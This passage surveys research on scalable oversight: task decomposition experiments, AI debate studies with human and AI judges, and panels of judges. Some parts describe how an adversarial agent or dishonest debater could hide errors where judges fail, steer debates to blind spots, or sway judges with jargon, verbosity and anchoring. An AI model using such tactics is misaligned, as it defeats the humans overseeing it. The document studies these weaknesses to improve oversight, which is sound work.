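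Because no one can tell where the judge will fail, Buhl and colleagues treat the agent's remaining errors as if it had deliberately saved them for cases the judge cannot catch and coordinated them to do as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and errs on at most 1 percent, the developer has to show that ten bad actions chosen by a capable adversary could not cause a disaster. The sketch therefore confines the agent to an offline data centre that the developer regularly resets, and leaves out questions that depend on value judgments.

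The argument still works only if the 1 percent figure holds for the questions this agent actually produces, including any it has learned to steer towards. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They are tentatively optimistic that human input could be improved with better tools for judges, better selection of judges, and rules that let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

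## Experiments that split tasks into small pieces

Only experiments can measure how often people or models make mistakes on small pieces of real work, though the consequences of a given error rate can be calculated from theory. Researchers have run such experiments since 2018, on tasks from simple lookups to research mathematics. The results depend on whether anyone knew beforehand how to split the task correctly, how independent the mistakes were, and whether anyone was trying to exploit those mistakes.

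### Leaf answers that could not be wrong

The amplification experiments of 2018 used five puzzles that a short program could split into smaller questions. In one of them, a rule sends each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied a given number of times, up to 63. To find where an item lands after 32 steps, the program asks the model where it lands after 16, then asks where an item starting from there lands after another 16. The splitting ends at single-step questions, whose answers the program looks up.

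These lookups were always correct, so mistakes could come only from the model, which answered the larger subquestions. Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy separately by how many splits a question needed. At each level, the program and model together were slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level down, because one correct answer required several correct answers from below. The model was also slightly less accurate than the combination it was learning to imitate. It still learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers.

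The program kept some of the model's mistakes from spreading. To find the first step on the shortest route between two points in a network, it collected two suggestions and looked up whether each was next to the starting point. If only one was, it used that one. When it detected an inconsistency while measuring a distance, it returned a question mark instead of a guess. This filtering worked so well because the lookups were always correct.

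The experiments therefore show that training can remain stable when a model's own errors affect its later training data, provided that the leaf answers are perfect and someone has supplied a correct way to split the task. The model's errors were not independent, since one model answered all the subquestions. But it was trained to predict answers, not to win a judge's approval, so training gave it no incentive to exploit anyone.

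### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, Ought tested decomposition with people by running a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone, but each player had only ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing over to someone new. Nobody told the players how to split the problems. In 48 hours of total work, they started 40 problems and solved four.

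Some players opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. Players made more progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on the same problem, and a mistake in one line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

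Each player built on the previous players' code, so their errors were far from independent, although nobody was trying to mislead anyone. The relay is weak evidence about leaf judgments because the main difficulty was working out what the small tasks should be. It is also weak evidence against decomposition in general, because most players had little practice, many problems had only a few players, and Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone.

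Some critics of factored cognition nevertheless thought the outcome was predictable from ordinary working life. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide mental work, yet they often do it badly. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both. In engineering, the best way to fix a faulty component may be to change a different one, which someone who sees only the faulty component will not think of. The critics accept that assembly lines and markets divide some work very well. But a general method of oversight needs almost every question to split well, since a single subquestion that does not split well can spoil the answer.

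Defenders reply that copies of one AI model can share a goal, so they have less reason than employees to play office politics. They add that developers can refine one procedure for working together and use it throughout the tree, whereas a company would have to train thousands of people in it. The critics answer that small start-ups have trouble coordinating even when everyone wants the same thing, and that organisations tend to get worse at coordinating as they grow. Some defenders had expected ten minutes to be too short for the harder relay problems, so the result did not change their minds much.

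Shared goals would remove some of the problems of human organisations, but they would not help a person who receives page 212 without knowing why it matters. They also would not stop persuasive errors from spreading, which is another of the critics' worries. A very large tree will produce some wrong but persuasive answers. People pass on the answers that convince them, so these errors will tend to travel further up the tree than unconvincing ones. The judges' weaknesses could therefore affect the verdict as if someone were exploiting them, even if everyone in the tree is honest.

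### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought later moved from solving problems in pieces to checking arguments in pieces, which tests leaf judgments more directly. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. Someone who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. Another reader of the whole review added quotations that undermined the case. Judges who had not read the review then each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

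If judges found any step of an argument unlikely, the claim counted as false. Ought built arguments for 51 claims and collected at least four judgments on every step for 49 of them. Without any argument, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones, and their median estimate was 50 percent for both. The table gives the best results for each type of argument among settings where at least four-fifths of the accepted claims were true.

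| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given the correct verdict 51 percent of the time. The arguments therefore helped, but the extra level of subclaims made a difference of only about two claims. Ought did not conclude that two levels were better than one.

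The method's main weakness was that it rejected more than half of the true claims. The two-level arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if the judges' errors were independent, the judges rejected about 19 percent of sound steps. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2 percent of the time. Ought hoped that larger trees would improve accuracy by making each step simpler, but by this estimate the steps would have to become much simpler for that to work.

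The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended on how Ought combined their estimates. For the two-level arguments, Ought got the best results by taking roughly the most doubtful judge's estimate for each step and accepting the step if that estimate was above 23 percent. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75 percent, only 55 percent of verdicts were correct. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new claims. A rule based on the most doubtful judge also gets stricter as more people judge a step, and some steps had more judges than others.

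Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, including steps supporting false claims, so they leaned towards believing what they read. Averaging their answers would have preserved this bias and let more false claims through. At one intermediate setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing.

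Sometimes the quotations themselves were misleading. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the reviewer's phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fit teenagers but referred to immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The evidence against this reading was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A judge could assess such a step sensibly and still be wrong, and more judges would have made the same mistake.

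Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the arguments, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. Those defending false claims had to pick quotations that made the claims look true. This put some pressure on the judges, but much less than a debater trained on thousands of the judges' verdicts would.

### A million moves without a mistake

The most impressive success for decomposition is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With the 20 disks used in the paper, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models could rarely write out a full solution for more than about six disks.

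Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the previous move, the current position and a simple strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it had not moved last time, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

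Several calls voted on each move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree. The winning answer is then correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The probability that a solution with s moves has no errors is the probability that voting selects the correct move at a single step, raised to the power s. If the model is wrong once in a thousand answers, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of completing the puzzle, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent.

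The system counts votes in software, so it avoids von Neumann's problem of a vote counter that makes mistakes. The total cost is about

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that the system keeps instead of discarding. If it discards none, an error rate of one in a thousand requires about three calls per move. To have a 95 percent chance of success with an error rate of one in ten, the system needs a lead of eight votes and about ten calls per move. A hundredfold increase in the error rate therefore only about triples the cost. Longer puzzles are also affordable, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves.

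This works only if the pieces are small. If each call had to produce 500 moves, two answers would have to match on all 500 for their votes to count together. With a 1 percent error rate per move, nearly every answer would contain a mistake, and the formula implies that voting would cost more than a hundred times as much as voting on single moves.

gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, completed the puzzle without an error when each move required a lead of three votes. Meyerson and colleagues had first tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently independent. But the sample contained only about 1 percent of the moves, so it would probably have missed a single move that the model tended to get wrong.

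Move 10,241 was such a move. It took 18 votes, far more than any other. One peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, beginning with 14 and ending with 2, and some answers treated disk 14 as the top one. In the sample answers, this misreading led to the same illegal move but two different descriptions of the resulting position. This split the votes for the mistake between two candidates, which helped the correct answer win.

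A single hard move can threaten the whole solution. If the model is right 60 percent of the time on a move and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer has a three-vote lead picks the wrong answer 23 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, this rises to 77 percent. Accuracy on the other million moves does not make up for an error, because every later call starts from a wrong position.

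Meyerson and colleagues reduced correlated errors by discarding suspicious answers before counting votes. They rejected any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread a stack, found three legal moves when there should have been one according to the instructions, and went back and forth until it ran out of space.

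The filter barely changed the average error rate, since so few answers were long. It mainly reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been at most one or two such moves. There were many more when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, and the strict filter removed some of them. They also suggest rewording the question between votes. This might help when the model misreads a stack in one particular layout, but not when it holds a false belief however the question is worded.

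### Why this success does not carry over to contested questions

Choosing the next move in the Towers of Hanoi requires only the previous move and the current position. But if the table on page 212 of the drug report and the summary use the word "fainting" differently, the table alone is not enough to decide whether the summary counts fainting correctly. Voting can make the answer to a narrow question more reliable, but it cannot supply information the question leaves out.

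Meyerson and colleagues also started with a strategy known to solve the puzzle, so a correct answer at every step guaranteed a correct result. Nobody has a list of questions that settles whether a drug is safer, and even a million correct answers wouldn't show that a question was missing. Even with a complete list, someone would still have to weigh the answers against one another.

Because the puzzle has known answers, the experimenters could measure how often the model was right before choosing k. On a contested question, they could measure only how often its answers agree. If nine out of ten answers from a model rate a trial as sound, the model may be right 90 percent of the time, or its answers may reflect a common misconception about trials. More votes would help in the first case but could do harm in the second. Votes are also harder to count when two assessments reach similar conclusions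 in different words.

Finally, nobody could choose which move came next in the puzzle. The model faced the position it handled worst once in a million moves, but a dishonest debater who knew of such a position would steer every debate to it.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and say that their main experiment tests only the former. They expect that some uncertainty in insight can't be removed. In a smaller experiment, they let the model propose ways to split up multiplication problems and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. The model was no longer given the split in advance, but arithmetic problems can still be split in many valid ways and have definite answers to check against.

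### Splitting proofs to find their errors

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because they are usually definitely correct or incorrect, but there is no list of the places where an error might be. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use decomposition to look for errors in AI-written proofs. They want to spare human experts from reading many bad proofs while discarding as few good ones as possible.

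Their system divides a proof into two parts and may divide each part again. A model checks the whole proof and every part for errors. The same model, acting as a validator, then judges whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It votes 16 times on each one, and the system rejects the proof if the share of "serious" votes for any suspected error reaches a threshold.

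Unlike in Ought's experiment, the model always has the full problem and proof, and the split only directs its attention. Nie and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had found that checkers who see an isolated piece may raise false alarms for lack of context. However, the design can't be used when the whole work is too long for the judge to read.

The table shows the share of invalid proofs the system rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones. All the results use gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues chose this OpenAI model partly because its relative weakness let them imitate problems beyond a checker's own ability.

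| Set of problems | Repeated votes on the whole proof | Split search and validation | With extra training for the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one in a hundred research proofs were valid, experts relying on repeated votes on whole proofs would have to read about 68 for every valid one they found. They would read about 45 with the split search and about 40 with the trained validator. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues picked the rejection thresholds using the valid proofs in the test set, whereas someone checking new proofs would have to choose a threshold beforehand.

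The experiment directly supports the idea that narrow questions can be easier to judge. On the research problems, Nie and colleagues measured how well the model's scores separated bad cases from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors. Adding more votes on the whole proof soon stopped helping, as one would expect if many of the remaining mistakes were systematic.

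A single accepted accusation is enough to reject a proof, so even a validator that rarely makes mistakes can reject many valid proofs when the search raises many false accusations. Taking more votes on each accusation reduces this risk when the validator's errors are random. On the research problems, raising the number of votes from 10 to 30 increased the share of invalid proofs rejected from 38.7 to 56.5 percent under the strictest condition, which allowed no valid proof in the test to be rejected.

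Most of the gain from looking at smaller pieces came from the first two rounds of splitting, although longer research proofs left more room for further gains. On Hard2Verify, extra training for the validator did not improve results because the limit was the search, and the validator cannot confirm an error that the search never suggests.

Nie and colleagues also ran the system with stronger models on 11 mathematical papers released by OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which human experts confirmed, but correcting them did not change the main conclusions. A checker that rejected every paper containing an error would therefore have rejected all 11. Someone still has to judge how much each error matters to the conclusion, which takes more understanding than finding a faulty line.

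Models produced the benchmarks' wrong proofs while trying to solve problems, and there is no sign that they were trying to fool this checker. But repeated attempts can expose a checker's weaknesses even without that intention. At the 5 percent setting, the untrained system passed 42 percent of invalid research proofs. If a problem-solving program submitted three wrong proofs and each had an independent 42 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass about 80 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues paired a version of their checker with such a program, and the combined system proved three open conjectures in the Langlands program, an area of mathematics that connects number theory with geometry. Human experts confirmed that the proofs the checker had passed were correct.

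## Experiments on the errors of individual human judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for psychology experiments to test whether people judge well enough for these schemes to work. It described debate as an amplifier that may reduce the bias of a judge who gives it up once someone points it out, but increase the bias of a judge who welcomes anything that supports it. Language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so the paper proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judges.

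In one informal experiment, two debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won. In another informal debate, about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it.

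Larger studies followed, with mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a long story and found that arguments for two competing answers did not help them pick the right one. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments, which did not help either. Judges chose correctly about 72 percent of the time with arguments and 75 percent without. Later studies hid the story from the judge and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and found that judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate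 and 74 percent with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and reported 88 percent for debate, 78 percent for consultancy and 60 percent for judges without help. These later results show that debate can help a judge who lacks a text that the debaters have, but they are a weaker test of whether it helps a judge who has the evidence and reasons badly about it.

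### Tricks of presentation

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a debater presents a case can sway the judge. The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The debaters took turns describing the scene, making their arguments and giving rebuttals. They could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

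Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered version, one side used one of four manipulations in its argument and rebuttal. Half the time, the side using the manipulation accused the real culprit, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of arguing for the truth. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

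| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Arranged information so that first impressions would dominate | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
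| Verbosity | Argued at greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

A side that would win half its debates without manipulation would therefore win about 59 percent when it used a manipulation and 41 percent when its opponent did. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, since at most 80 people judged debates of each kind. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion.

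Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none of them away. Otherwise they had a model rewrite it. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what a debater could achieve by trying out a few drafts on a simulated judge beforehand, and are not an estimate of the average effect of jargon or long speeches.

The opponent's speeches were also unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. In a real debate, the opponent could object that the jargon is empty or that there is a third option. The experiment shows that a trick can sway judges when it goes unchallenged, but it does not test debate's central claim, which is about what happens when the opponent objects.

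Judges who spotted the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But judges answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it manipulative.

Overall, the judges were barely more accurate than a coin flip. They found the culprit 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of speaking order. But each story kept the same order in all its versions, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and some of the difference may come from how hard the stories were.

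Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, while those who wrote about other things, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46 percent. This is encouraging for decomposition, because a well-chosen leaf question can direct every judge to the physical evidence. But more careful judges may have been more likely to notice that evidence, in which case pointing it out to the others would help less than these figures suggest.

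### Judges who have already made up their minds

The judges in most debate studies had no reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with an AI model. Each method had 448 sessions.

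| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but those figures compare debate with consultancy. The two gains differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, and the 4.7 points could easily be due to chance. At the start, judges who accepted the scientific consensus were only slightly better at judging particular claims, so an overseer could not have found reliable judges just by asking about their general beliefs.

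Even among judges who began with the right answer, about half switched to the wrong one when a single adviser argued against them. An opposing adviser offers some protection, and Carro and colleagues (2026) also found that people correct their judgments through debate. But debate corrected only 33 percent of the wrong answers that judges had been at least 70 percent sure of, compared with 62 percent of those they had held with low confidence. After the debate, judges were still wrong about three claims in ten.

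### Checking an answer that is usually right

People who oversee an AI system often know what it has concluded and that it is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how this knowledge affects their judgment. It first re-examines transcripts from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model alone. On exam questions, participants were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often when they sent none. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

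That strategy can produce a gain without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70 percent. A model is also right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know, their joint score is 82 percent, although nobody has checked the model's reasoning. A better model that also knows everything the person knows would score 82 percent alone, so the person would add nothing.

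The transcripts do not prove this, because people also send more messages when a question is hard. The pattern was absent for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. This fits the explanation, since nobody could have known those answers beforehand, but the gain on those questions must then have come from something else.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with a language model. Participants answered correctly 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they also saw short arguments for both answers. The model alone was correct 75 percent of the time.

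In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look into. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with suggestions and 74 percent without them. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done as well by accepting every answer without research.

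Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding nothing can be a good reason for confidence if a search would probably have exposed a mistake, but these searches were unlikely to. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would help steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

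A leaf judge who does not know which answer the AI system prefers would be less prone to this bias. The finding also weakens the case for debate somewhat, because most studies compare debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than they did when they heard a leading model argue for its best answer.

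### When experts disagree about a single sentence

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to data on leaf judgments. It contains five sets of worked solutions in which experts marked the errors. One set consists of 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. At least two experts read every sentence and flagged any that were illogical, untrue or misleading. The share of sentences that exactly one expert flagged was 16 percent in Lojban, 17 percent in contract law, 20 percent in surgery and 23 percent in evidence law.

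Two experts reviewed each sentence about surgery and disagreed on 20 percent of them. If every sentence is either sound or flawed, one expert was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 10 percent, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake. The earlier example of a tree with 64 leaves used an error rate of 1 percent. At 10 percent, such a tree would be free of mistakes only about once in 850 attempts. Some of the disagreements were probably about whether a fault was worth mentioning, so the experts' error rate on plain questions of fact may have been lower.

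Experts had more trouble with questions that Recchia and colleagues had selected for difficulty. A version of GPT-4 had answered four-fifths of these 319 medical exam questions wrongly. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, with access to the internet and the model's reasoning, yet each agreed with the official answer only 51 to 59 percent of the time. For 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues set those aside because the official answer might have been wrong, or might have reflected American practice where the clinicians knew British practice. A debater who steers towards hard questions could leave a judge with similar questions, on which even specialists cannot agree.

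One clinician reviewed all the questions and learned partway through that the model usually got them wrong. Before learning this, the clinician agreed with the model 69 percent of the time and with the official answer 46 percent of the time. Afterwards, both figures were 58 percent. This is weak evidence, because the other clinicians' answers hardly changed, but it suggests that an expert's judgment can also depend on how much they trust the system they are checking.

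### Judging a debate and judging a leaf

The debate studies measure a different skill from leaf judgment. The judge of a whole debate reads several exchanges, decides which disagreements matter and weighs them against each other, while a leaf judge settles one narrow point.

People can make more errors in whole debates than they would on the basic judgments alone. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Khan and colleagues found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Errors with these causes are weak evidence of how well the judge would have answered a narrow question.

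A judge who misreads one quotation in a long debate may still reach the right verdict because other evidence supports it, but when the verdict depends on a single leaf judgment, a mistake in that judgment decides the debate. A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. In the programming problems in FindTheFlaws, experts found faults in half of the AI-written explanations that were right about whether the code worked.

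Speech length and speaking order may influence the judge less at a leaf, where the judge reads a sentence and a table instead of speeches. But a single sentence can still contain jargon or a misleading quotation.

Judges could make more errors against debaters that have learned from many verdicts how to win them over, and none of these human studies used such debaters. Michael and colleagues relied mostly on university debaters, and Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Rahman and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, only gave a model instructions. Irving and Askell had warned that judges should face skilled debaters, since beginners may lose just because they haven't practiced lying.

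### What an experiment on leaf questions would need

A direct test would start with problems whose answers and errors experts already know, such as those in FindTheFlaws. Debaters would split each problem until they reached questions that a person could answer in a few minutes. The experimenters would then test judges on those questions. If they wrote their own questions instead, they might favour examples that suit the method, as Ought's staff did when they chose claims that short arguments could support.

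Many people should answer each question, and some of them should answer it again a few weeks later, to separate random errors from systematic and shared ones. No judge in the studies above answered the same question twice under the same conditions, so those studies can't be used to separate these errors.

The experiment would also have to be large, because showing with 95 percent confidence that judges err less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 judgments without a mistake. Even a sample that size would usually miss rare blind spots. If people reliably misjudge one question in a thousand, 300 random questions will include none of those 74 percent of the time. The experimenters would therefore need to let the debaters learn from the judges' earlier verdicts, and then measure the error rate again on the questions the debaters now steer towards.

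An experiment could show some judges only the leaf question and others the same question with the whole debate, which would show how much the missing context matters. AISI has called for experiments on how small changes to the input affect oversight methods that use human judges. A simple first experiment would be to reword leaf questions without changing their meaning.

Finally, the questions should vary in how much judgment they require. In the cat-or-dog game, the judge only had to look at the colour of a pixel. Deciding whether the table on page 212 supports a sentence in the summary takes more thought, and deciding whether a flaw in a drug trial is serious takes more still. An experiment that covered this range could show how far a question has to be broken down before people answer it reliably.

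## Experiments on panels of judges and the errors they share

An obvious way to guard against one person misjudging a leaf question is to ask several people. In theory, extra judges remove random errors but do little about errors that most of them share, so the benefit of a real panel depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap.

Carro and colleagues tested panels directly, using 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. Their debates covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they have not. Roughly half chose correctly, so the experimenters could compare judges whose prior beliefs were correct with judges whose beliefs were mistaken.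 The judges then chose between two narrower statements, one fitting each general belief. They read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The questions were simple, and no outside expert had checked the statements.

### Panels of people

| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
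| Alone, with debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Among people who judged alone, debate corrected 21 percent and misled 4 percent. Those with a mistaken prior belief improved most, from 20 to 44 percent correct, which is still worse than guessing. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and consultancy does not. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the contrast with consultancy is less certain. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, and with only 92 and 80 people in the two groups, chance could explain the gap between their final scores.

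Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels after the experiments, by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points under both majority voting and confidence-weighted voting, but most of that gain comes from the debate, because the comparison is between the same groups before and after reading it. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 59 percent of individuals were right after the debate. Majority voting added about four points to that, and weighting by confidence added three more, or two extra groups out of 72. Both differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

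Before the debate, voting seems to have lowered accuracy in groups where most members shared a mistaken belief. These groups were right 19 percent of the time, while individuals with the mistaken belief were right 28 percent of the time.

Weighting by confidence makes sense for these judges, since people who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone in that analysis. But confidence is a useful weight only if nothing has inflated it, and both consultancy and discussion inflated it. When people talked in groups of two to four in an online chat for three to ten minutes, their confidence rose from 66 to 71, while the number who were right fell from 80 to 79 out of 127.

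### Panels of AI judges

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues had to create mistaken judges. They used the system prompt to tell each model to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may interpret these instructions as contradictory, so some of the results may reflect how it follows instructions rather than how it revises its beliefs.

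Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68 percent of the time when the correct side came first and 27 percent when that side came second. A panel of Gemma judges reading the same transcript would share this error, but showing half of them the arguments in reverse order would at least make them disagree.

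With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50 to 60 percent and GPT-4o from 54 to 61. Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed overall, because debate tended to push it further towards its assigned beliefs.

Carro and colleagues built most of their AI panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Majority voting after the debate was right 54 percent of the time with three judges and 56 percent with seven, with no reliable difference. The design of the panels helps explain these results. The majority belief in every panel had a one-judge lead, two to one or four to three, and the experimenters made that belief mistaken in half of them. Three-judge panels were right 95 percent of the time when the majority belief was correct and 12 percent when it was mistaken. The experiment confirms that voting can't remove an error most of the panel shares, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary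 panels share one, because the experimenters set that rate.

AI judges' confidence was also a worse guide to correctness than people's. The AI judges were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were correct.

### What happens when judges confer

Discussion made panels of identical judges slightly less accurate, and requiring three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Part of that drop of about 5 points may be an effect of scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted as wrong the 4 percent of panels that never agreed.

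Panels that mixed five models from three companies did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. With three, it rose from 60 to 63 percent, which could be chance. But the seven-judge panels had been at 61 percent before the debate, so they ended only three points higher. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas. Carro and colleagues did not test independent voting by mixed panels, which would have been the most useful comparison for anyone designing a jury.

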